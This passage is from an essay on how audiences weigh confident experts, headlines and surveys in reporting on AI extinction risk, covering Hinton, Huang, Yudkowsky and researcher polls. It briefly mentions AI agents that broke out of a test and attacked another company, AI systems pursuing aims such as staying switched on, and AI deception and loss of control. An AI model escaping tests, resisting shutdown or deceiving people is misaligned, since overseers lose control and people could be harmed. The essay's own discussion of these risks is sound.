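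Imagine that two researchers predict which of two AI models will do better on a series of tests, and both are right 65% of the time. One always says he is 65% sure, and the other always says he is 95% sure. They are right equally often, but a viewer who sees each of them once will probably be more impressed by the second.

Judging speakers by their confidence often works, because people who know a subject tend to be surer of their answers. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney think listeners do this because, without other information, they assume confidence is a valid sign that someone is right. But *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that experts and novices are often about equally overprecise, meaning too sure that the true answer lies within a narrow range. It explains that experts' predictions are more accurate, but experts also give narrower ranges. Some kinds of experience raise confidence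 without improving accuracy.

Listeners can turn against a confident speaker who makes a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony. In one, described in *The Psychologist*, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They first found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one, but reversed their judgment after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In two later experiments by MacCoun and colleagues, also with opposing witnesses to a car accident, people believed the witness whose confidence had matched their accuracy. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

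This correction works only if people discover the mistake, and on the main question, whether AI will cause human extinction, they may never do so. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to think less of the people who called it impossible. If humanity survives to 2036, that will not refute Hinton's 10%, because he thought survival was much more likely than extinction. A speaker therefore risks less by sounding certain about extinction than by making smaller claims that people can check. For example, Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports Hinton's warning that AI could cause a major incident this year or next, such as a temporary failure of financial or energy systems.

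The confidence heuristic also has limits. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) found that expert witnesses were most credible when they showed moderate confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is highly certain. The future of AI is uncertain, so Hinton's remark that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk may have made some viewers trust him more. These studies used students, mock jurors and invented advisers, and none tested how people respond to a famous scientist talking about the end of the world.

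### Titles that follow a speaker everywhere

When *Newsnight* posted on X a clip of its interview with Hinton, it called him a Nobel Prize winner and the "so-called 'Godfather of AI'". Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) put both labels in its headline and began by saying that few scientists have his authority to speak about artificial intelligence. Few do have his authority on how neural networks learn, but the article is about the chance of human extinction, which also depends on biology, security and politics.

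In the interview that Știrile ProTV reports, Hinton went further from his field. He said he believed that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but do not care about them, because they would rather make money. Ten years at Google may have taught him something about technology executives, but his research gives him no special insight into what Altman cares about. The article that reports the accusation introduces him as a Nobel laureate.

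Reporters sometimes exaggerate speakers' roles or achievements, which makes them seem more authoritative than they are. 凤凰网 described Jacob Coxon as a top AI safety researcher at Anthropic, although he had worked on pretraining. Știrile ProTV credited Hinton with formulating the concept of a neural network in the 1970s, about three decades after Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described one. Both errors are small, and there is no sign that either man encouraged them.

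Jensen Huang said of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*. In The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, he says that people who become chief executives start to think they know everything. His example of a reckless forecast is Hinton's claim, about ten years ago, that AI would make radiologists obsolete. AI did spread through radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists, and Hinton has admitted that he gave too much weight to image analysis. He was largely right about that part of the job, which was closest to his own research, but wrong about the job as a whole. Huang's complaint applies equally to him, since running a chip company does not qualify anyone to rule out extinction.

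In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, carried the name of either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students were more likely to move towards the article's view if they thought Oppenheimer had written it. This comparison exaggerates the effect of a respected name, because American students in 1951 had reason to distrust *Pravda*. But four weeks later, the advantage of the trusted sources had mostly disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the claims better than who had made them. A source's name may therefore matter most when people first hear a claim, and looking into the speaker afterwards may come too late.

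### What editors cut

Hinton hedged his answer on *Newsnight* heavily. According to NDTV, he first said the risk was very hard to estimate because nobody had ever created beings that might soon be smarter than people. He then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but immediately added that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one.

The programme's own post, which NDTV Profit reproduces, began after that part of the interview, with Derbyshire reading the 10% back to Hinton and exclaiming when he said yes. Viewers could still notice the cautious phrase "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but they couldn't tell that Hinton thought nobody could estimate the risk properly. The headline in 凤凰网 went further than Hinton's phrase, saying that AI disaster was getting closer and that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity was not scaremongering.

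The articles represented Hinton's view better than their headlines did. 凤凰网 printed his caveat in bold type, and Infobae explained that he had not offered the percentage as a prediction. Neither headline included his remark that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk of only 1%, which is more alarming than the 10% because he was rejecting lower estimates outright. The editing therefore simplified his view without consistently making it more frightening.

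Huang told CBS News, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, that 2030 was not going to be the end of the world and that there was a 0% chance of it. Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* dropped the time limit from its opening, which said that, according to Huang, the technology "doesn't pose an extinction risk to humanity". The full quotation, with the date, came two sentences later. Other outlets kept the date in their headlines, including Fox Business, in Revell's (2026) *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, and the celebrity news site TMZ, whose summary joked that he was ruling out an apocalypse only for the next four years.

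Editors may cut a source's doubts because they expect readers to trust the source less for admitting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when an article said that a figure was uncertain, but they trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Most of the loss came when the article expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range. The figures concerned measurable subjects such as unemployment and migration, so the result may not apply to a guess about extinction. Still, it suggests that caveats reduce trust less than editors may expect.

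### How a guess starts to look like a finding

Repetition can make one interview look like several sources. 凤凰网, for example, took Hinton's 10% figure from a Business Insider article about his *Newsnight* interview.

Hinton was also answering a question that already contained the number. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the risk within a decade at more than 10% when he backed Coxon's warning. Derbyshire's question used the same figure and period. The BBC's post attributed the prediction to an Anthropic researcher, while 凤凰网 attributed it to Coxon. After the interview, newspapers could report that two experts had arrived at about 10%, but Hinton's answer was not independent of the figure in the question. He had been giving estimates of 10% to 20% before the interview, so he wasn't just agreeing with it.

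When people repeat a number, they may attach it to a different outcome. On *Newsnight* the number was the chance that AI kills everyone. Scribner describes Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance of "societal collapse", which could leave billions of survivors, and Geo News calls it a 10% or greater risk of "catastrophic consequences". International Business Times Australia listed Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% for "civilizational catastrophe" and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and called them "different numbers on the same claim". These are estimates of different outcomes, and only Yudkowsky's is conditional on companies building superhuman AI. A reader who treats them as four estimates of the same thing will overestimate how much support each has.

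People tend to find a statement more believable when it is repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared in every session but not for new ones. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found something similar for opinions in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007). People who had read the same opinion several times thought more of the group shared it, even when every repetition came from a single member. Audiences are in a similar position when several outlets report one interview.

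Outlets also repeat optimistic claims. Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies of AI in the news, which found that coverage was largely positive and presented AI mainly in economic terms. Most of those studies predate the current alarm, so they do not describe the news in late 2026, but for years the claims readers saw most often were probably about growth and new products.

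One remedy is to repeat the caveat along with the claim. Scribner put Hinton's "wild guess" remark directly below Huang's attack on Hinton's estimate, so readers learned that Hinton himself agreed with part of the criticism.

### How selection alone distorts

An outlet can mislead its audience without misquoting anyone. Suppose that, of 100 researchers in a field, 40 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 40 at 5%, 15 at 20% and 5 at 90%. The median estimate is 5%, but the five highest estimates pull the mean up to 9.9%.

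A producer who wants a lively debate invites one researcher who says 1% and one who says 90%. Their estimates average 45.5%, about nine times the median researcher's estimate. Picking two researchers at random would produce this pairing only 4% of the time. The 55 researchers who say 5% or 20% are not represented, and viewers may conclude that the field is evenly split, although eight times as many researchers say 1% as say 90%.

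| Researchers on air | Average estimate that viewers hear |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 9.9% |
| One who says 1% and one who says 90% | 45.5% |
| Only those who say 20% or more | 37.5% |
| Only those who say 5% or less | 3% |

The last two rows show what an outlet with a settled opinion might produce. International Business Times Australia conducted no interviews for its article on the five figures. It collected quotations from five worried people under a headline about leading experts and gave their critics a couple of sentences, which still described LeCun as working for Meta. The headline made clear that the article would present only the case for worry, but readers could not tell from the article how common that worry is.

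Telling viewers how many researchers hold each view might not be enough to stop a debate between two of them from misleading people. Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told all participants how many experts took each side on a series of economic questions. Those who also read comments from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing the questions on which nearly all the experts agreed from the ones that divided them, apparently because two people arguing are more memorable than a number.

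### What happens when people read warnings about AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, dealt with its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

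That second result is evidence against the view of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination and other present damage. It isn't conclusive, because their complaint is also about what researchers study and what politicians find time for, which a survey of the public can't measure. The experiment also shows only what people say soon after reading a few headlines, not what they believe a month later. And because it didn't vary who gave the warning, it can't show how much more persuasive a warning is when it comes from a Nobel laureate.

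### "Everyone dies" and "zero chance"

Extreme confidence is sometimes justified. It is not arrogant to say that a particular lottery ticket will lose, or that a ten-year-old will lose to a top chess program. In the chess case, people can be sure who will win without predicting a single move. Yudkowsky used the chess comparison in *Time* magazine in 2023, and it is a fair reply to critics who want to know exactly how an AI would kill everyone. But confidence in the chess program rests on an enormous number of past games and on the fact that the program is designed to win. There is no such record for superhuman AI, and a large part of the dispute is about whether such an AI would act against humans at all.

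A near-certain conclusion can also follow from uncertain premises. Suppose survival requires five precautions to work, each has a 50% chance, and the success of one does not affect the others. The chance that all five work is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the chance of extinction is about 97%. Huang could use the same calculation to argue the opposite. If a catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a 10% chance, its probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether survival or catastrophe requires every one of several events to occur, and whether those events are independent. If the five precautions tend to work or fail together, perhaps because a well-run laboratory would take all of them, the chance of survival could be close to 50%.

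To justify near-certainty, Yudkowsky would have to show that survival has several separate requirements, that meeting one of them does little to help with the rest, and that nobody could learn from an early failure in time to correct it. He would also have to allow for a mistake in his own argument:

P(claim) = P(argument is sound) × P(claim, if it is sound) + P(argument is flawed) × P(claim, if it is flawed)

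If he is 90% sure of an argument that makes extinction 99% likely, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, his overall figure should be about 90%. That is still terrifying, but it puts the chance of survival at one in ten instead of one in a hundred. To stay near 99%, he would need to be almost sure the argument has no serious flaw, even though researchers as worried as Bengio and Hinton have not adopted his conclusion. An outsider therefore has good reason to call him overconfident, although his forecast could turn out to be right. Being wrong doesn't prove overconfidence either. A witness who confidently identifies a man, but actually saw the man's identical twin, had excellent grounds for the identification.

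Huang's claim is easier to defend because it covers only the years to 2030. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that deployed systems cannot take control of humanity, and four years is a short time to go from there to extinction, so a very low estimate might well be justified. An estimate of exactly zero is harder to justify because no evidence could ever change it. Evidence revises a probability by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Huang probably means that the risk is too small to bother with, as most people do when they say there is no chance of something.

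Even so, Huang would have to show that no AI built in that time could kill everyone by any route, including by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that people would stop any AI that could. He told CBS News that the warnings are "not grounded in science". If he is right, there is no scientific basis for saying 10%, but it doesn't follow that there is one for saying 0%. According to Geo News, Hinton made much the same point on CNN, saying Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody could accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. If Huang were 95% sure of his reasoning and would put the risk at 5% if it were wrong, his estimate should be 0.25%, or 1 in 400. People treat that as zero in ordinary conversation, but few would board an aircraft with the same chance of crashing.

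### Whether to refuse a platform

If airing a claim on *Newsnight* makes it more believable whether or not it is true, broadcasters could decline to invite people who make overconfident claims. The philosophers Natascha Rietdijk and Alfred Archer defend a kind of gatekeeping in *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping* (2021). They worry about false balance, which presents two sides as equal when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided, and want journalists to use good judgement about whose views they pass on. Time is harsher, calling reporters "bullshitters", a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, if they give a platform to people they know are mistaken or uninformed.

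Airtime is also limited, so a programme that invites one researcher leaves out hundreds of others, none of whom can reasonably claim to have been censored. When a producer gives the slot to whoever sounds most certain, a better-calibrated researcher loses it. A tough interview might not undo the effect of the invitation, since viewers may remember the claim and the guest's Nobel Prize better than the interviewer's questions.

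The word "knowingly" is hard to apply to AI risk. Time adapts a line by the writer Janet Malcolm to say that a journalist lives at the mercy of people whose knowledge he is "too ignorant to fully understand". An editor who can't tell whether a 10% estimate of the risk is right can't tell whether 0% or 90% is too extreme to broadcast. He would probably go by what respectable people were saying at the time. In 2015 that could have kept the fear of extinction off the air, and in some newsrooms today it might exclude LeCun. If the excluded researcher turned out to be right, the public would have missed the warning or the reassurance when it was most useful.

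An outlet that refuses to host a dissenter can also lose its audience's trust. After arguing with Joe Rogan about self-appointed experts, Douglas Murray insisted in a newspaper column that expertise still exists, but conceded that experts' serious mistakes had made growing public distrust of them inevitable. People who already suspect that broadcasters hide things will take the exclusion of a famous dissenter as confirmation. The dissenter can also go elsewhere, as Coxon did when he posted on X, where nobody had to ask him what he meant by "could" before his warning spread. Turning such a person away may do more to spare him difficult questions than to reduce his audience.

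The public has another reason to hear from people with unpopular estimates. Experts have no special authority on how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits of AI, and the public can't discuss that sensibly after hearing only one estimate of the risk.

Refusing a guest is easiest to justify when an editor can check the fault himself, for instance if the guest has invented his credentials or keeps repeating a quotation he knows to be false. An editor can't check an extreme probability this way, and he can do more good by keeping the time limit and the caveat next to the number, reporting what other researchers think, and asking the speaker what would change his mind. CBS News did some of this with Huang. It told readers that demand for AI chips had helped make Nvidia worth $5.3 trillion, and asked him why Americans should trust him on safety given his company's incentives. He replied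 that Nvidia's success depends on the safe deployment of AI products. That is a reasonable answer about products that fail and drive customers away, but it leaves open whether he would be the first to notice a danger that had not yet reduced Nvidia's sales.

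## What agreement and disagreement among researchers show

An editor who can't tell whether 10% is a sensible estimate of the risk can still find out how many researchers would give a similar one. Goldman lists agreement from other experts as evidence that novices can use, and it has served the public well on climate change, where nearly all specialists agree. AI researchers are much more divided. What their opinions show depends heavily on whom pollsters ask, how they word the question, and whether the researchers who agree reached their views independently.

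### The lesson from climate reporting

The best-known examples of false balance, which treats a lopsided dispute as an even one, come from climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were helping to warm the planet and the view that natural changes explained the warming. Yet in 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, concluded that most of the recent warming was probably due to human activity. The reporters were following the ordinary professional rule of getting a comment from each side.

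Quoting experts from both sides can mislead even readers who know how many experts hold each view. In Derek Koehler's experiment, such quotations made people less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on questions where nearly all the experts agreed.

In 2019 Alexander Petersen, Emmanuel Vincent and Anthony Westerling compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 highly cited climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles. In mainstream outlets the gap was only 1%, but near-equal coverage still overrepresents a small minority. The comparison probably exaggerates journalists' preference for contrarians, because the researchers found the contrarians through their public activity and the scientists through their citations.

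This lesson only partly applies to AI risk. Climate scientists agreed about something that had already happened and that they could measure, whereas AI researchers are guessing about systems that don't exist yet. A producer who pairs Hinton with LeCun isn't hiding a consensus, because in the largest recent survey about half the researchers put the risk at 10% or more and half put it lower. Pairing Yudkowsky with Huang is more misleading, since few researchers are as certain as either of them.

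False balance is still possible on narrower questions. Alarmed and unalarmed researchers mostly agree that the AI systems now in use can't take control of humanity, so a debate with one guest on each side of that question would mislead viewers. Reporters can also make the opposite mistake and suggest a consensus that nobody has found, for example by writing "experts warn" in a headline.

### What machine-learning researchers say

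*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys that AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run since 2016. The project invites people who have published at leading machine-learning venues, whether or not they have studied AI risk.

In the 2023 round, 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those invited. The most general question about catastrophe was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that, across several wordings, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes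 more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the project's next round, published in September 2026. The project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. On the same general question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

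These results are already dated, because the researchers answered in December 2024, before AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. The survey also probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. A more recent poll provides much weaker evidence. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. However, respondents could have meant very different probabilities by "plausible", such as 2% or 60%.

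Low response rates matter if worried researchers are more likely to reply. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the others, their true share would be about 34%, not 51%. If they were half as likely to answer, it would be about 68%. In 2023, most of the groups that AI Impacts checked responded at similar rates, which eases concern about bias from factors such as where people work but can't show what non-respondents believe.

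The pollster's interests also matter to a novice judging the results. The project's blog includes a post called "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes", so its staff aren't neutral. They take their invitation list from publication records, which gives them little room to pick people with the answers they want, but they have more influence over the wording of the questions.

### How the wording changes the answer

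AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four wordings of the extinction question. Three produced a median of 5%, and the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, produced 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but mentioning loss of control seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

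Forecasts of when AI will surpass people are even more sensitive to wording. In the latest round, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and nobody has a good explanation for the 56-year gap.

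How worried people seem about AI risk also depends on what they are asked. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about fraud. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 round, 83% of researchers thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

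### What a median hides

The mean rose by only about two percentage points between 2023 and the next round, even though the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few of them change their minds. An increase from 49% to 51% in the share who say 10% or more can be enough. The median for a similar question was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), although another team got 2% from a slightly different question.

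A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. It is 10% in a field where every researcher puts the risk at 10%, and also in one where 49% of researchers put it at 0.1%, 2% at 10% and 49% at 90%. A novice could reasonably adopt the 10% figure in the first field, but nearly every expert in the second rejects it.

The real answers are somewhere between these extremes. The mean is well above the median, so some respondents must have given very high figures. A government deciding what to spend on prevention has reason to consider those figures, because it has to plan for the chance that the worried minority is right.

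### Machine-learning authors, safety specialists and forecasters

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. Respondents were to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs as well as a typical person, then estimate the chance that the long-run effect would be extremely bad (an existential catastrophe).

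| Group | Replied | Mean chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 6% |

The most worried group's figure was four times the least worried group's. Müller and Bostrom had organised the conferences that the first two groups attended, which probably explains why so many of them replied. The overall mean of 18% depends on how many replies came from each group, so it reflects who was on the mailing list as much as what researchers in the field think.

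Later surveys show differences at least as large, though they also differ in date and wording. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. The 44 who replied gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3% among AI specialists and about 0.4% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-range questions. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* partly attributes this to the kind of people who choose to attend.

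A novice can't easily tell which group to trust. Researchers who publish on machine learning may never have studied how AI could cause a catastrophe, many safety specialists were worried about AI before they entered the field, and superforecasters have no practice predicting this kind of event.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. In an earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers rated their familiarity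 with AI safety as moderate.

This might mean that people would worry more if they knew the arguments. But it might also mean that people who find the subject unconvincing don't read about it, just as most people who reject astrology can't name its technical terms. Some may also have come across the argument without learning its name. Field's finding is most useful for judging individuals, since a researcher who dismisses the danger but can't describe this argument gives a novice little reason to rely on the dismissal.

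The two clusters disagree about how likely a disaster is and how much that risk should matter to their work, but 78% of Field's experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Experts' views also differ by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth. Laboratory staff may be less sceptical because they have seen unreleased systems, or because they work among people who talk about explosive growth every day, and 25 interviews can't separate the two explanations.

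### What the risk specialists ranked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks, not only extinction. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Where the team could track invitations, 20% of the people invited completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form.

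Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the period to 2030. Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts' mean estimate of the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe was 21.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, followed by the concentration of power at 18%. The mean estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, affordable precautions, the two highest estimates fell to 12%.

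A catastrophe in this study could be more than a million deaths, but it could also be a financial loss of over $100 billion in which nobody died, so these numbers are not estimates of extinction risk. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the risks overlap and a single event could count under several of them. At 10% each, that calculation would wrongly give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

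They also say that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who don't. They used means rather than medians, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, which are the most relevant to extinction. The ranking also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when experts named their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity.

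The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of specialists, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, every month alongside members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the method. In June 2026 the institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the specialists' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The demanding definition required AI to beat the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Although these dates don't measure danger, someone who expects such systems in 2050 will usually see less risk in the next decade than someone who expects them in 2028.

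The panel's specialists disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the specialists put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

Even the institute that wrote the questions once misreported an answer. It had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. In its report, the institute first described this as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the text after a reader objected. The difference matters because someone who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

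### When more names add evidence

Suppose five researchers all say the risk is high, and each would be twice as likely to say so if it were high as if it were low. Each opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the five reached their opinions independently, a listener can multiply the ratios to get 32. If one researcher formed an opinion and the other four repeated it, the combined ratio is still 2.

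The table shows the effect on a listener who starts with a 20% belief that the risk is high.

| Who agrees | Combined likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 2 | 33% |
| One researcher and four who repeat him | 2 | 33% |
| One researcher and four who check his reasons a little (1.2 each) | 4.1 | 51% |
| Five who judged independently | 32 | 89% |

Goldman makes the general point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener has taken the guru's opinion into account, his followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many followers there are. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong. A follower's agreement is evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

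A second researcher can meet this condition by reaching the conclusion independently, for example by running her own experiment. She can also meet it by listening to the first researcher's reasons, looking for objections he hadn't considered, and accepting the conclusion only after answering them. The Delphi study used something like the second method, since its experts saw each other's reasons. But they also saw each other's numbers, so by the third round some may have moved towards the group's view without being persuaded by the reasons.

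The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener could assume experts were independent unless there was evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. He also concluded that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. Even if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists, he wouldn't think a novice should switch sides.

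The same reasoning limits what a survey can show. If the errors in people's estimates are correlated, averaging more estimates soon stops helping. With *n* estimates and an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the average is only as reliable as this many independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the judgments of 1,580 researchers had a correlation of 0.1, a figure invented for illustration, they would provide about as much information as ten independent judgments. Nobody knows the true correlation on AI risk, but these researchers attend the same conferences and read the same news about AI, so it is unlikely to be zero. A huge sample gives a good measurement of what researchers think but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

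### Open letters, echoes and shared schooling

An open letter shows who agreed to sign it, but not how many people saw it and declined. The letter that Hinton and Bengio signed in October 2026 had about 400 signatures from scientists. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, and 34% said the same about faster development. If the people who replied resemble everyone invited, each group has more than 6,000 members, far more than either would need for a letter of that size.

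Signatories also see who has already signed. If someone signs because Hinton did, their signature is better evidence of their respect for Hinton than of anything about AI. But signing under one's own name can be risky, particularly for an employee whose company dislikes the letter. A letter is good evidence that some serious scientists are worried, but poor evidence of how many are.

The warnings of September 2026 are harder to count as separate opinions. Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Coxon had been reporting the opinions of colleagues, including Hubinger, so a reader who counts both men may be counting Hubinger's opinion twice. Hubinger's reply is strong evidence that Coxon described his colleagues accurately, but much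 weaker evidence that they are right.

Other researchers then gave similar warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as saying he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term. Christiano had worried about this for years, but the short timescale was new. This change in his view adds to the earlier warnings only if it was prompted by new evidence rather than by the public alarm.

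Higher figures followed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, though the passage it cites gives no date. It also says that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to accept. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews.

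Shared influences make agreement less informative in both camps. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s, Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs in the 1990s, and the three wrote a review of deep learning together in 2015. When Hinton and Bengio both became publicly alarmed in spring 2023, they were old colleagues reacting to the same new systems. Many younger safety researchers read the same few authors, especially Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and some have the same funders. Many unworried researchers remember earlier decades when researchers promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it, and many work for companies that would rather not slow down.

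Hinton and LeCun have similar training but disagree about AI risk. If knowing how neural networks learn were enough to settle the question, they would probably have settled it by now. Their dispute suggests that their conclusions depend on something else, such as their views about what goals future systems will have or how well institutions will respond. A novice should therefore look for claims that both camps accept. When an unworried researcher accepts that a particular experiment shows deception by an AI, or a worried one accepts that a particular danger is exaggerated, that is stronger evidence than the same claim from someone whose position it supports.

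### Whether to wait for agreement

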